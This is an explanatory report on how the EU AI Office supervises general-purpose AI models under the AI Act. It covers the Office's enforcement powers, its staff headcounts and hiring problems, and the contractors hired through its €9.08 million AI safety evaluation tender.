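# Technical expertise at the EU AI Office: staff, contractors and the scientific panel

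## The AI Office and the tasks that need technical expertise

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that supervises general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power, through this office, to demand documents from the models' developers, test the models, request changes and impose fines. This work requires people who know how the models behave and how to measure that behaviour. The Commission relies on its own specialists, paid contractors and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts who can formally alert it to serious risks. Critics argue that this combined expertise is insufficient for the task.

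### The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it covers AI systems, meaning finished products, and it sets stricter requirements for more dangerous uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, and gives exam scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk uses.

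A separate chapter of the Act covers models, the trained components on which products run. One model can be built into thousands of products whose makers have little means of inspecting it, so some duties have to fall on its developer. The legal definition, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, covers a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can become part of many downstream systems. It excludes models still in research or prototyping.

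The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. Companies outside the EU are included, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and offering a model through a download, a cloud service or an application programming interface (API, a channel through which other software can use the model) counts as placing it on the market. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that this exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

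Every provider must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Providers must also keep technical documentation, except for free and open-source models without systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. A voluntary Code of Practice, finished in 2025, gives providers one way to show that they meet these duties.

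The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers started on 2 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that from August 2026, answering requests for information and, where necessary, giving access to models "will become mandatory".

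### When a model counts as having systemic risk

The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. A standard example is help with making chemical or biological weapons. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model is classed as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

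A common approximation is that training a language model takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold of 10²⁵. With 17 trillion tokens, the model would exceed the threshold.

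The presumption is convenient because a developer can estimate computation before anyone has tested the model. But a provider whose model is above the threshold may argue that the model's actual capabilities create no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Someone at the AI Office must then judge whether the evidence is good enough.

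The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the training computation, and the kinds of input and output (Prighter, *Annex XIII*). A recital (an explanatory paragraph at the front of the law) adds the number of users and the model's level of autonomy (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 51*). No formula combines these criteria. The Commission must also amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with technical progress, because better training methods let developers get the same capability from less computation, and a fixed threshold then catches fewer of the models it is meant to cover.

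### A directorate of the Commission

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not a separate agency. The Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission, and under the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89*, every reference to the office is a reference to the Commission. In practice it is Directorate A of DG CONNECT, the Commission department for digital policy. It therefore recruits under the Commission's staff rules and depends on the Commission's budget, and its formal decisions are Commission decisions.

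*Article 88* (Mishcon de Reya) gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise general-purpose models and requires it to entrust this work to the AI Office. According to the accompanying recital, the purpose is to make the best use of expertise concentrated at EU level. Under *Article 64* (European Commission), the Commission is also to develop the Union's expertise in AI through the office.

A Commission decision of January 2024 provided for the office. The Commission presented its structure on 29 May 2024, with five units, as reported by Bonini (2024), in *The Office for Artificial Intelligence of the European Union is born*, and the reorganisation took effect on 16 June. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page now shows six units:

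- Excellence in AI and Robotics
- Regulation and Compliance
- AI Safety
- AI Innovation and Policy Coordination
- AI for Societal Good
- AI in Health and Life Science

The office has a Lead Scientific Advisor and an adviser for international affairs. The AI Safety unit, known internally as A.3, is mainly responsible for model evaluation. It also works with industry to identify systemic risks and ways to reduce them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Why work at the EU AI Office?* (2024). The Regulation and Compliance unit works with the member states on applying the Act consistently. Much of the rest of the directorate funds research or promotes the use of AI, so the office's total of more than 125 staff is a poor measure of how many people supervise models.

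### The enforcement powers, in the order of a case

A case would normally begin with monitoring. Under Article 89, the AI Office may take the actions needed to check that providers comply with the Act and with any approved code of practice they have signed. Downstream providers, the companies that build products on someone else's model, can lodge complaints. At this stage a specialist has to judge whether a model needs closer examination, for example because the training computation a company reports seems implausible, or because an update may have made the model so much more capable that the last risk assessment no longer describes it.

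Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation it must keep and any further information necessary to assess compliance. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission sends the request. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

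Interpreting what providers report may be the hardest part. Suppose a provider reports that its model failed a set of hacking tasks. That result depends on what instructions and tools the testers gave the model, how long they let it work, whether its training to refuse dangerous requests was still active, and how many attempts it got. A model that solves a task in 5% of independent attempts has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts, since 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92. A report based on one attempt per task would greatly understate what an attacker who keeps trying could do with that model.

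Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's full ability. The AI Office has to establish whether the provider's evaluation did this. The Office must specify what information it wants when it makes a request, so its staff need to know in advance which details would settle the question.

Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives. It may do so to assess compliance, if the information from the provider was insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. It can investigate systemic risks even if the provider's information was sufficient. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf.

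The Act itself left fairly open how much access a provider must give, mentioning APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July 2026, is far more specific. Access may extend to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the infrastructure that hosts it, and everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can set minimum speeds, which matters when a test consists of thousands of long runs. It can also make the provider switch off logging to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation, since a provider that could read the test questions could train later versions to pass.

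Choosing which of these powers to use takes technical expertise. Testers with only an API can send inputs and read outputs, while testers with the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests and see what it can do without its safeguards. The access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, so the Commission needs a technical reason for each item of access it requests, and it must list those items in a formal decision with a time limit. If the decision leaves out something important, the model could appear safe only because the testers lacked the access to find a problem.

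After an evaluation, the Commission may request corrective measures under Article 93 of the AI Act. It can ask a provider to comply with its basic duties, to mitigate a systemic risk about which an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding. The Commission needs technical expertise to judge whether a measure would reduce the risk. For example, a filter that blocks dangerous requests may stop casual users but fail against anyone who rewords the request, and a recall cannot retrieve weights that users have already downloaded.

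In urgent cases, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage and a prima facie infringement, meaning one that appears established at first sight. In such cases, the Commission's experts would have to advise on incomplete evidence.

Article 101 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the rules, gave misleading information, refused access or ignored a requested measure.

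Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider's outside technical experts can examine the file, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission's evidence therefore has to withstand challenge by opposing experts, who might ask whether another team can reproduce the test result or whether a competent developer would have noticed the problem at the time. An evaluation that was good enough to open discussions with a provider may not be good enough to support a fine.

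### What the digital omnibus changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It kept the Commission's exclusive powers over models and widened the AI Office's responsibility for AI systems. Under the original recitals (reproduced in SpringLex, 2024), the office was to supervise a system built on a general-purpose model if the same provider supplied both.

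The new Article 75 gives the AI Office exclusive competence over such systems and extends it to cases where the model and the system come from two companies in the same group. It also adds AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, or that qualify as one themselves. National authorities remain responsible for several areas, including AI in products under certain EU safety laws, critical infrastructure, and systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities or financial institutions. The change has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

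For these systems, the office can inspect business premises, order companies to keep data and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Articles 89 to 93 contain no express power to inspect premises, so the office now has some stronger powers over a chatbot than over the model it runs on.

The wider remit brings a different kind of technical work. The omnibus added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026 and covers both tools built for this purpose and systems where such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate. When an image generator is part of a large platform, the AI Office is responsible for testing whether its safeguards work. The Office will have more technical work when the rules for high-risk systems begin to apply in December 2027 and August 2028.

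Legislators added a paragraph to Article 64 that entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources", though the budgetary procedure still applies. A recital goes further and calls for enough permanent staff with in-depth technical expertise, but recitals only guide how a law is interpreted and do not oblige the Commission to hire anyone.

### Who advises and who decides

The AI Office works alongside three advisory bodies, none of which can order an AI provider to do anything. The AI Board represents national governments. According to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VII*, it has one representative per member state, and the AI Office attends without a vote. The Advisory Forum brings together interested parties, including AI companies. Members of the scientific panel serve as individual experts and must be independent of AI providers.

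| Body | Members | Part in supervising general-purpose models | Advises or decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Commission staff | Monitors providers, evaluates models, prepares measures and fines | Acts for the Commission, which takes the binding decisions |
| AI Board | One representative per member state | Coordinates national authorities; the AI Office must consult it before an evaluation | Advises |
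| Advisory Forum | Industry, start-ups, academia, think tanks and civil society | Gives the Commission and the Board technical advice and stakeholders' views | Advises |
| Scientific panel | 60 independent experts | Advises on risks, classification and testing methods; can issue alerts and ask the Commission to request information | Advises |

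## In-house technical staff: who they are and how they are hired

The AI Office has more than 140 employees, but most of them do not test or analyse AI models. The total includes lawyers, policy officers, economists, administrative assistants and people who run research programmes. The office recruits its technical specialists mainly on fixed-term contracts, from among EU citizens, at salaries far below those at the companies it supervises. It has still attracted some well-qualified people, but the Commission took 18 months to appoint a head of the AI Safety unit and even longer to find a lead scientific adviser.

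### Who counts as technical staff

The AI Office's technical staff, usually called technology specialists, are the people it hires for scientific or technical skill in AI. According to a July 2026 recruitment call, the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), they develop and run tests of models' capabilities and systemic risks, follow developments in the field, and investigate possible infringements in teams with lawyers and policy experts.

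The same call has separate profiles for legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. Legal officers work on guidelines and investigations. Operations specialists track the office's dealings with each provider, including missed deadlines, and paralegals organise evidence and case files. The office also employs policy officers. The European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024) required them to have at least three years' experience in EU digital policy. Enforcement needs all of these people, but few lawyers could tell whether a provider's test of its model's hacking ability showed the full extent of that ability.

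The Commission is looking for ten kinds of technology specialist:

- AI and machine learning specialists, who know how developers train large models and build agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own)
- AI software engineering experts, who build and run complex AI systems
- AI safety specialists, whose skills include model evaluation, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings)
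- AI security specialists, who protect model weights from theft or study how AI helps hackers
- AI risk-area specialists, who combine knowledge of AI with expertise in a particular danger, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation or loss of control over AI
- AI infrastructure specialists, who understand the chips and data centres used for training
- AI sociotechnical specialists, who run experiments and surveys on AI's effects on society
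- AI audit and compliance specialists, who check systems and models against legal requirements
- AI strategic foresight and quantitative analysis experts, who forecast capabilities and model the economics of AI
- Technical project managers

Even an exact count of technology specialists would probably overstate how many people can test a model, because the job title covers different kinds of work. An infrastructure specialist could check whether a provider's estimate of its training computation is plausible, and a safety specialist could design an evaluation. A forecaster or project manager with the same job title might be unable to do either.

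The title "technology specialist" also covers more than one kind of employment. Most calls are for contract agents, who are Commission employees on fixed-term contracts. But Luca Massarelli, a specialist with a background in national cyber defence, is a seconded national expert, according to a European Internet Forum speaker profile. Seconded experts work for a public body in their own country, which lends them to the Commission for a time, so a count of contract agents would leave them out.

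### The published headcounts

In early 2024, the Commission initially planned for about 100 staff. Euronews (2024) reported that 80 would come from outside the Commission and 20 from other parts of it. By the end of May, the planned total was 140, according to Eunews (2024). Both totals covered the whole office.

The office took about two years to reach 140 staff. Around the start of 2025, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wrote in European Business Review that it had about 85 staff, of whom only about 30 worked on implementing the AI Act. In May 2025, Kroet, in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*, reported that the office had 100 staff and that the Commission wanted 140 by the end of the year. A Commission web page from about the same time, data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*, referred to "more than 100 experts". Their subjects included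 healthcare and international cooperation, so "experts" seems to have meant all staff.

The AI Office had more than 125 staff by the autumn of 2025 and planned to recruit another 35 before the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

The most useful official figures date from June 2026, when Henna Virkkunen said the AI Office had more than 140 staff. More than 40 of them worked in the AI Safety unit, "the majority of whom have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity". Her reply, quoted by Agence Europe, was to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament. He had asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules, following news about Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities.

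Public figures suggest that the unit that evaluates models has roughly 20 to 40 technical employees, since a majority of its 40 staff could mean anything from 21 people to nearly everyone. Other units may employ a few technology specialists as well, since the July 2026 call also recruits for Regulation and Compliance. The office needs expertise beyond cybersecurity, the one field that Virkkunen named. For example, a network security specialist may not be able to judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a biological weapon.

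In late July 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. Two months later, the New York Times put the AI Safety unit at about 40, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The gap is small enough that departures, vacant posts or differences in how national experts on loan are counted could explain it.

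Stan's headline leaves out the Regulation and Compliance unit, whose staff also work on enforcement, when it presents these 36 people as the whole enforcement team. Probably not all 36 can test models, because Virkkunen's reply says only that a majority of their unit has a technical background.

| Date | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | About 100 | Planned total | Euronews |
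| May 2024 | 140 | Planned total | Eunews |
| Around the start of 2025 | About 85 | Total, with about 30 working on the AI Act | European Business Review |
| May 2025 | 100 | Total | Kroet |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Total | Transformer |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | Total, with more than 40 in the AI Safety unit | Agence Europe |
| July 2026 | 36 | Unit that evaluates models | Stan |
| September 2026 | About 40 | AI Safety unit | Uuk |

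### The first recruits

The Commission began recruiting technology specialists in March 2024, before the office had its present structure, and held a second round in July. The two rounds produced 27 specialists, according to Transformer. Calls for legal and policy officers followed in December.

The first member of the AI Safety unit was Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and RAND, an American research organisation. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and has a similar task to the unit's.

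Transformer found public LinkedIn posts showing that at least two people left the AI Office for the UK institute in 2025. That would be a small loss for the office as a whole, but a noticeable one for a technical team of a few dozen if both were specialists.

### The head of the safety unit and the lead scientific adviser

The two senior posts for leading the technical work were vacant when the office's structure took effect in June 2024. According to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024), the Commission had found people for all the other leading positions.

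In June 2024, Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024) relayed a report that the AI Safety unit would be headed by Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act. Tudorache did not take up the post, which stayed vacant until December 2025, when it went to Matthieu Delescluse, according to *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Delescluse had two decades of experience in digital policy, which is useful for running a Commission unit but different from a career in AI research. His appointment left the office still short of a senior scientist.

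The lead scientific adviser was supposed to fill that gap. The Commission advertised the post in November and December 2024. The adviser would lead the office's scientific approach to general-purpose AI, focusing particularly on testing and evaluating models alongside the safety unit. By May 2025 the Commission had received "dozens of applications", Kroet reported, and a senior official said recruitment was continuing. The office still had no adviser in December 2025.

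The post went to Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* dates the appointment to when the EU was beginning to enforce key provisions of the Act, which suggests the summer of 2026, more than a year and a half after the Commission advertised the job. Abate and Delescluse are the most recently reported holders of the two posts.

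The delay mattered because the adviser was supposed to help build the team. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* (2024), Petropoulos and Reddel argued that the adviser would strongly influence hiring, and that the office would struggle to attract other scientists without a well-qualified leader. They thought it very unlikely that the EU institutions already employed a suitable person, so they urged the Commission to invite leading researchers to apply.

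The Commission did appoint a scientist from outside when it chose Abate, but the safety unit already had about 40 people by then, so the adviser had no part in choosing most of the first team. The office also recruited Brauner, Möller and Grosse-Holz while both posts were empty. This counts against the strongest version of Petropoulos and Reddel's argument, because it shows that some good specialists were willing to join without a well-known scientist in charge. Outsiders can't tell how many others stayed away because there wasn't one.

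### From application to contract

In its July 2026 call, the Commission expects to have about 40 openings for contract agents at the office during 2027, mainly in the Regulation and Compliance unit and the AI Safety unit. The openings are for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. The call gives no breakdown by profile, so technology specialists could fill anything from a handful to a large majority of the posts.

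The EU sorts contract agents into four function groups by level of work. Technology specialists, legal officers and operations specialists belong to group IV, the highest, and paralegals to group III. Candidates must be citizens of an EU country, have completed any compulsory military service and provide character references. They also need a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second.

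The call requires legal officers to have a law degree and two or three years of relevant experience, depending on the degree. For technology specialists, it lists skills but sets no minimum years of experience, which makes it easier for young researchers to qualify in a field where much of the relevant experience is recent.

Applicants must register in the database of the European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO), which handles recruitment for the EU institutions, and send the AI Office a separate form expressing interest. The deadline for the form was 8 September 2026. Applicants who send the form without registering cannot be selected.

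The office then keeps the forms and searches them whenever a post becomes vacant. It may invite the best-matched candidates to take EPSO's computer-based multiple-choice tests, attend an interview, or both. Candidates must pass the tests before the Commission can hire them, but they can apply without having passed them. Neither an invitation nor a pass guarantees an offer.

This arrangement lets the office draw on one pool of candidates for many vacancies, but it is less convenient for the candidates. Someone who applied in September 2026 might hear back in January 2027, in the following autumn or never, and might well accept another job in the meantime.

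Successful candidates receive a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend up to a total of six years. They are legally classed as "contract staff for auxiliary tasks", although they may have to decide whether a model is safe to sell in Europe.

Conflict-of-interest rules also apply to these posts. EU staff generally may not deal with a matter in which they have a personal interest, financial or otherwise, that could impair their independence. This matters in practice for anyone who joins from an AI company and still holds shares in it.

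### Pay

Several critics have blamed the office's hiring problems on pay. Transformer found that job postings in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year (roughly €46,500 to €101,000 at the exchange rate in its article). Take-home pay compares better with other employers' than these figures suggest, because EU staff pay a tax to the EU instead of national income tax, and some also receive an allowance for living abroad.

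Technical employees at the top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year, over eight times the highest salary in those postings. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" in AI. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, pointed to rigid pay scales that make it hard for the Commission to offer more to candidates it especially wants. The UK's AI Security Institute has been able to pay more than the British civil service usually does.

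The Commission's later budget figures do not suggest a large rise. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that widened the office's responsibilities, estimated staff costs of €4.858 million in 2027 for 48 contract agents and national experts, or about €101,000 per person. This is the average cost to the employer across several kinds of job, so salaries would usually be lower.

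Yet people have accepted these terms. Möller left Google for the office, and the adviser's post attracted dozens of applicants. Low pay probably narrows the field to specialists who care more about the work than the salary, or who would otherwise work in universities, where pay is no better. This pool may be large enough to staff a team of 40. Low pay is a greater handicap when the office needs someone with recent experience of training the largest models, because few people outside the leading companies have it.

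### Citizenship

The requirement of EU citizenship excludes many candidates, including most American, British, Indian and Chinese researchers. EU citizens who work abroad can still apply, and two of the three early recruits named above came from British institutions. But Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that there was little AI talent of European nationality to draw on. Many sought-after people had moved to the United States for higher pay or preferred cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

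The EU citizenship requirement has exceptions, but using one can provoke political opposition. In 2023 the Commission chose Fiona Scott Morton, an American economist, as its chief competition economist. According to Kroet, the Commission told critics that EU institutions may employ people from outside the EU under certain conditions if the service needs them. Scott Morton withdrew after a backlash that included criticism from the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The Commission said it would prefer a European for the post of lead scientific adviser.

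Transformer reported that pressure to spread jobs among the 27 member states had slowed hiring further. Baneth doubted that any written rule required this balance and thought it was more likely an unspoken political wish. Since the Commission does not publish the names of candidates it rejected, outsiders cannot easily check how often nationality decided who was hired.

The UK's AI Security Institute can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. It started in 2023 and by August 2025 had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. Open recruitment is probably one reason it grew faster than the AI Office. But the institute also pays more than most of the civil service, and the British government exempted it from many of the usual procedures. It began with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office, according to the Centre for Future Generations, a think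 tank. Because of these other differences, the comparison cannot show how much of the gap is due to citizenship rules.

### Slow procedures and short contracts

The evidence shows most clearly that hiring was slow. The European Commission opened its first call for technology specialists in March 2024 and said in December that this recruitment was still under way. It planned a quicker process for legal and policy officers, with applications closing in mid-January 2025, interviews soon afterwards and the first hires starting in the spring.

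Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that works to reduce risks from powerful technologies, told Transformer that some potential recruits had taken other jobs while they waited. The institute wants the AI Office to be larger and gives money to Transformer's publisher, but Uuk's claim is consistent with the Commission's dates. A researcher with an offer from an AI company would have little reason to wait nine months for a lower salary.

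Slow general hiring procedures do not fully explain the two senior vacancies. The Commission advertised the adviser's post separately and received plenty of applications, but left it empty for more than a year. Either few applicants met its requirements or it could not agree on whom to choose.

The effect of short contracts is harder to judge. The six-year limit has not yet forced anyone out, because a specialist who joined in the second half of 2024 could stay until the second half of 2030. There is also no public evidence that the two people who left for the UK institute did so because of their contracts. But a one-year initial term may put off people who would have to give up a secure job and move to Brussels.

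The main drawback for the office would come when an employee leaves after six years, taking knowledge of how particular providers test their models and where earlier reports were weak. Successors would have to learn this again, perhaps in the middle of a case. The July 2026 call offers only fixed-term posts, despite the omnibus recital on permanent staff.

These obstacles have affected who joined the office and how quickly more than its eventual size. In May 2024 the Commission planned for 140 people, whom it aimed to have by the end of 2025. It reported more than 140 in June 2026, so it reached its target up to six months late. To employ many more specialists, it would have needed a bigger plan and more money.

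### The budget for posts

In February 2024 the Commission told Euronews that it was not counting on extra funding for the AI Office in the EU's 2021 to 2027 long-term budget. The office therefore had to grow with money and posts from existing programmes.

The European Commission's omnibus proposal of November 2025 included the first detailed public estimate of the AI Office's additional staffing needs. The Commission calculated that the office would need the equivalent of 53 full-time employees for its new tasks, which were supervising many more AI systems and running an EU-level regulatory sandbox, where companies can test new products under supervision before release.

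The office would cover 15 of the 53 posts with people it already had:

- five permanent officials
- five contract agents with legal and procedural skills
- three contract agents for the sandbox
- two people with IT and administrative skills, to manage the office's software for handling cases

The other 38 posts would be new. All were for external staff, a category that includes contract agents and seconded national experts, so the Commission was not asking for new permanent officials. The money would come from the Digital Europe Programme, which funds the development and use of digital technology. For 2027 the Commission planned to pay these supervisory staff from the part of the programme's budget meant to promote AI.

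The Commission wanted these posts for its work on AI systems such as chatbots. It described current staffing as "only sufficient for the current scope of supervision", and so asked for no extra people to supervise the models themselves. Some officials in the office thought it was already understaffed, according to a Politico report cited in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The proposal noted that the two kinds of work overlap. When one company makes both a model and a chatbot that runs on it, specialists who test the chatbot also learn something about the model.

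The Commission appears to have obtained the 38 posts. On 31 July 2026, two days before its enforcement powers began, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people, who would start monitoring AI companies. McNeil does not link this figure to the omnibus proposal, but the numbers match. If all 38 were added to the total in Virkkunen's reply, the office would have about 180 staff. Only some of them would be technology specialists, because supervising products also requires lawyers and case handlers.

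The 40 or so openings for 2027 may be in addition to these 38. They may also include some of the same posts, if those are still unfilled, or replacements for people who leave. The openings depend on the EU's annual budget for 2027 and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. The European Commission reserved the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment.

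## Outside contractors and other expertise from beyond the office

The AI Office also gets technical help from people it does not employ. Consultancies and research groups design tests for the most serious risks, and run some of them for the Commission, under contracts worth about €9.08 million. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a particular model, and it has researchers in another department, the Joint Research Centre. The contracts bring in rare skills, but they pay for the equivalent of only about 15 full-time specialists. The office also needs capable staff to use the contractors' work.

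### Contractors, appointed experts and Commission scientists

A contractor provides services to the Commission under a contract won in a tender, which is a public competition for bids. The contract sets the tasks, the price and the duration, and the contractor chooses the people who do the work. The contract does not give the contractor the right to demand anything from an AI provider.

Under Article 92(2) of the AI Act, the Commission can appoint an independent expert to evaluate a particular model on its behalf. The expert may be a member of the scientific panel, but must meet the same legal criteria as the panel's members either way, including expertise in AI and independence from providers. Because the evaluation is done under the Commission's powers, the expert can work with the model's weights or internal systems if the Commission's decision covers them.

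The Joint Research Centre (JRC) is the Commission's science service. Its researchers already work for the Commission, so the AI Office can collaborate with them without a tender or a formal appointment.

One person could have more than one of these roles. A biologist working for a contractor might help design a test, and the Commission might later appoint the same biologist to run it on a provider's unreleased model. The appointment would require a separate decision, because winning a contract does not by itself meet the conditions of Article 92.

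### The tasks in the safety tender

The office's main contracts come from a tender that opened in July 2025. The European Commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, describes the tender as support for monitoring providers and assessing the risks of their models. Bids were due by 25 August, and the Digital Europe Programme provides the money, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025).

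The tender has six lots, or separate contracts. Five cover one kind of systemic risk each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber offence; loss of control over AI; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination on a large scale. Contractors on these five lots have similar tasks, though the scope varies:

- hold workshops with the AI Office to produce risk models (accounts of how an AI model could lead to harm), scenarios and thresholds
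- develop new evaluation tools that only the Commission can use
- fit existing public evaluations into the same framework
- write a reference procedure and a reporting template for risk assessments
- carry out complex evaluations on demand, including red-teaming and uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without a model's help
- brief the office regularly on new models, incidents, safeguards and ways of eliciting a model's abilities

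For biological weapons, a workshop might divide an attack into stages and conclude that most amateurs would fail at the laboratory work. The threshold could then be based on how much a model helps with that stage. For example, the Commission might investigate further if a model doubled the share of novices who completed a harmless procedure requiring similar skills. The contractor could screen many models with a cheap set of written questions and run an expensive uplift study only on those that scored well.

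SecureBio (2026), one of the organisations working on the CBRN lot, says it will adapt existing tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. It will also write new tests for threats that existing ones miss, and measure how human experts perform. Without the human results, a model's score is hard to interpret. Even a score of 40% would be worrying if trained virologists averaged 25% on the same questions.

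The Commission has good reason to keep the new tools private. Once test questions are online, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then score well only because it has memorised the answers.

The thresholds and the reference procedure could also make the office less dependent on the companies' own standards. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that access to models is not enough, because providers still partly decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. Lena proposes a public taxonomy of these choices. The tender instead gives the Commission its own methods, against which it can compare a provider's choices.

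Lot 6 covers the software the tests run on. The contractor supplies an "agentic evaluation interface", support with cloud infrastructure and a method for running many kinds of benchmark (standard sets of test tasks). Agentic tests need more equipment than written questions. To test whether a model can break into a computer network, for example, testers have to build a simulated network, give the model tools, let it work for hours and record every step. A shared interface saves the other contractors from each building their own.

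### Budgets and winners

*Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) gives a budget for each lot, and these add up to the total that the Commission announced. The Romanian tender database licitatia.ro, in *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT* (2025), put the estimated value at €9.33 million when the call opened, which differs from that total by less than 3%.

| Lot | Budget | Average per year over three years | Known contractors |
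|---|---|---|---|
| 1. CBRN risks | €1.80 million | €0.60 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI |
| 2. Cyber offence | €2.00 million | €0.67 million | Capgemini (lead), Wavestone, LNE |
| 3. Loss of control | €1.80 million | €0.60 million | Not identified |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | €1.20 million | €0.40 million | Lead not identified; FAR.AI is a subcontractor |
| 5. Sociotechnical risks | €1.20 million | €0.40 million | Technopolis Group and partners |
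| 6. Agentic evaluation interface | €1.08 million | €0.36 million | Not identified |
| Total | €9.08 million | €3.03 million | |

FAR.AI, which leads the CBRN consortium, is a nonprofit founded in 2022 that does technical research on AI safety. According to FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the work will last three years. SecureBio specialises in biological threats and SaferAI in risk modelling. The subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for CBRN expertise and Equistamp for building the evaluations.

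The cyber contract went to larger, more conventional suppliers. Capgemini, a French consulting and technology company with more than 410,000 employees, leads a consortium with Wavestone, another consultancy, and the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), France's public measurement and testing laboratory (Capgemini, 2026). The consortium will model new threats, such as AI systems that find and exploit software flaws automatically, and assess AI models on demand.

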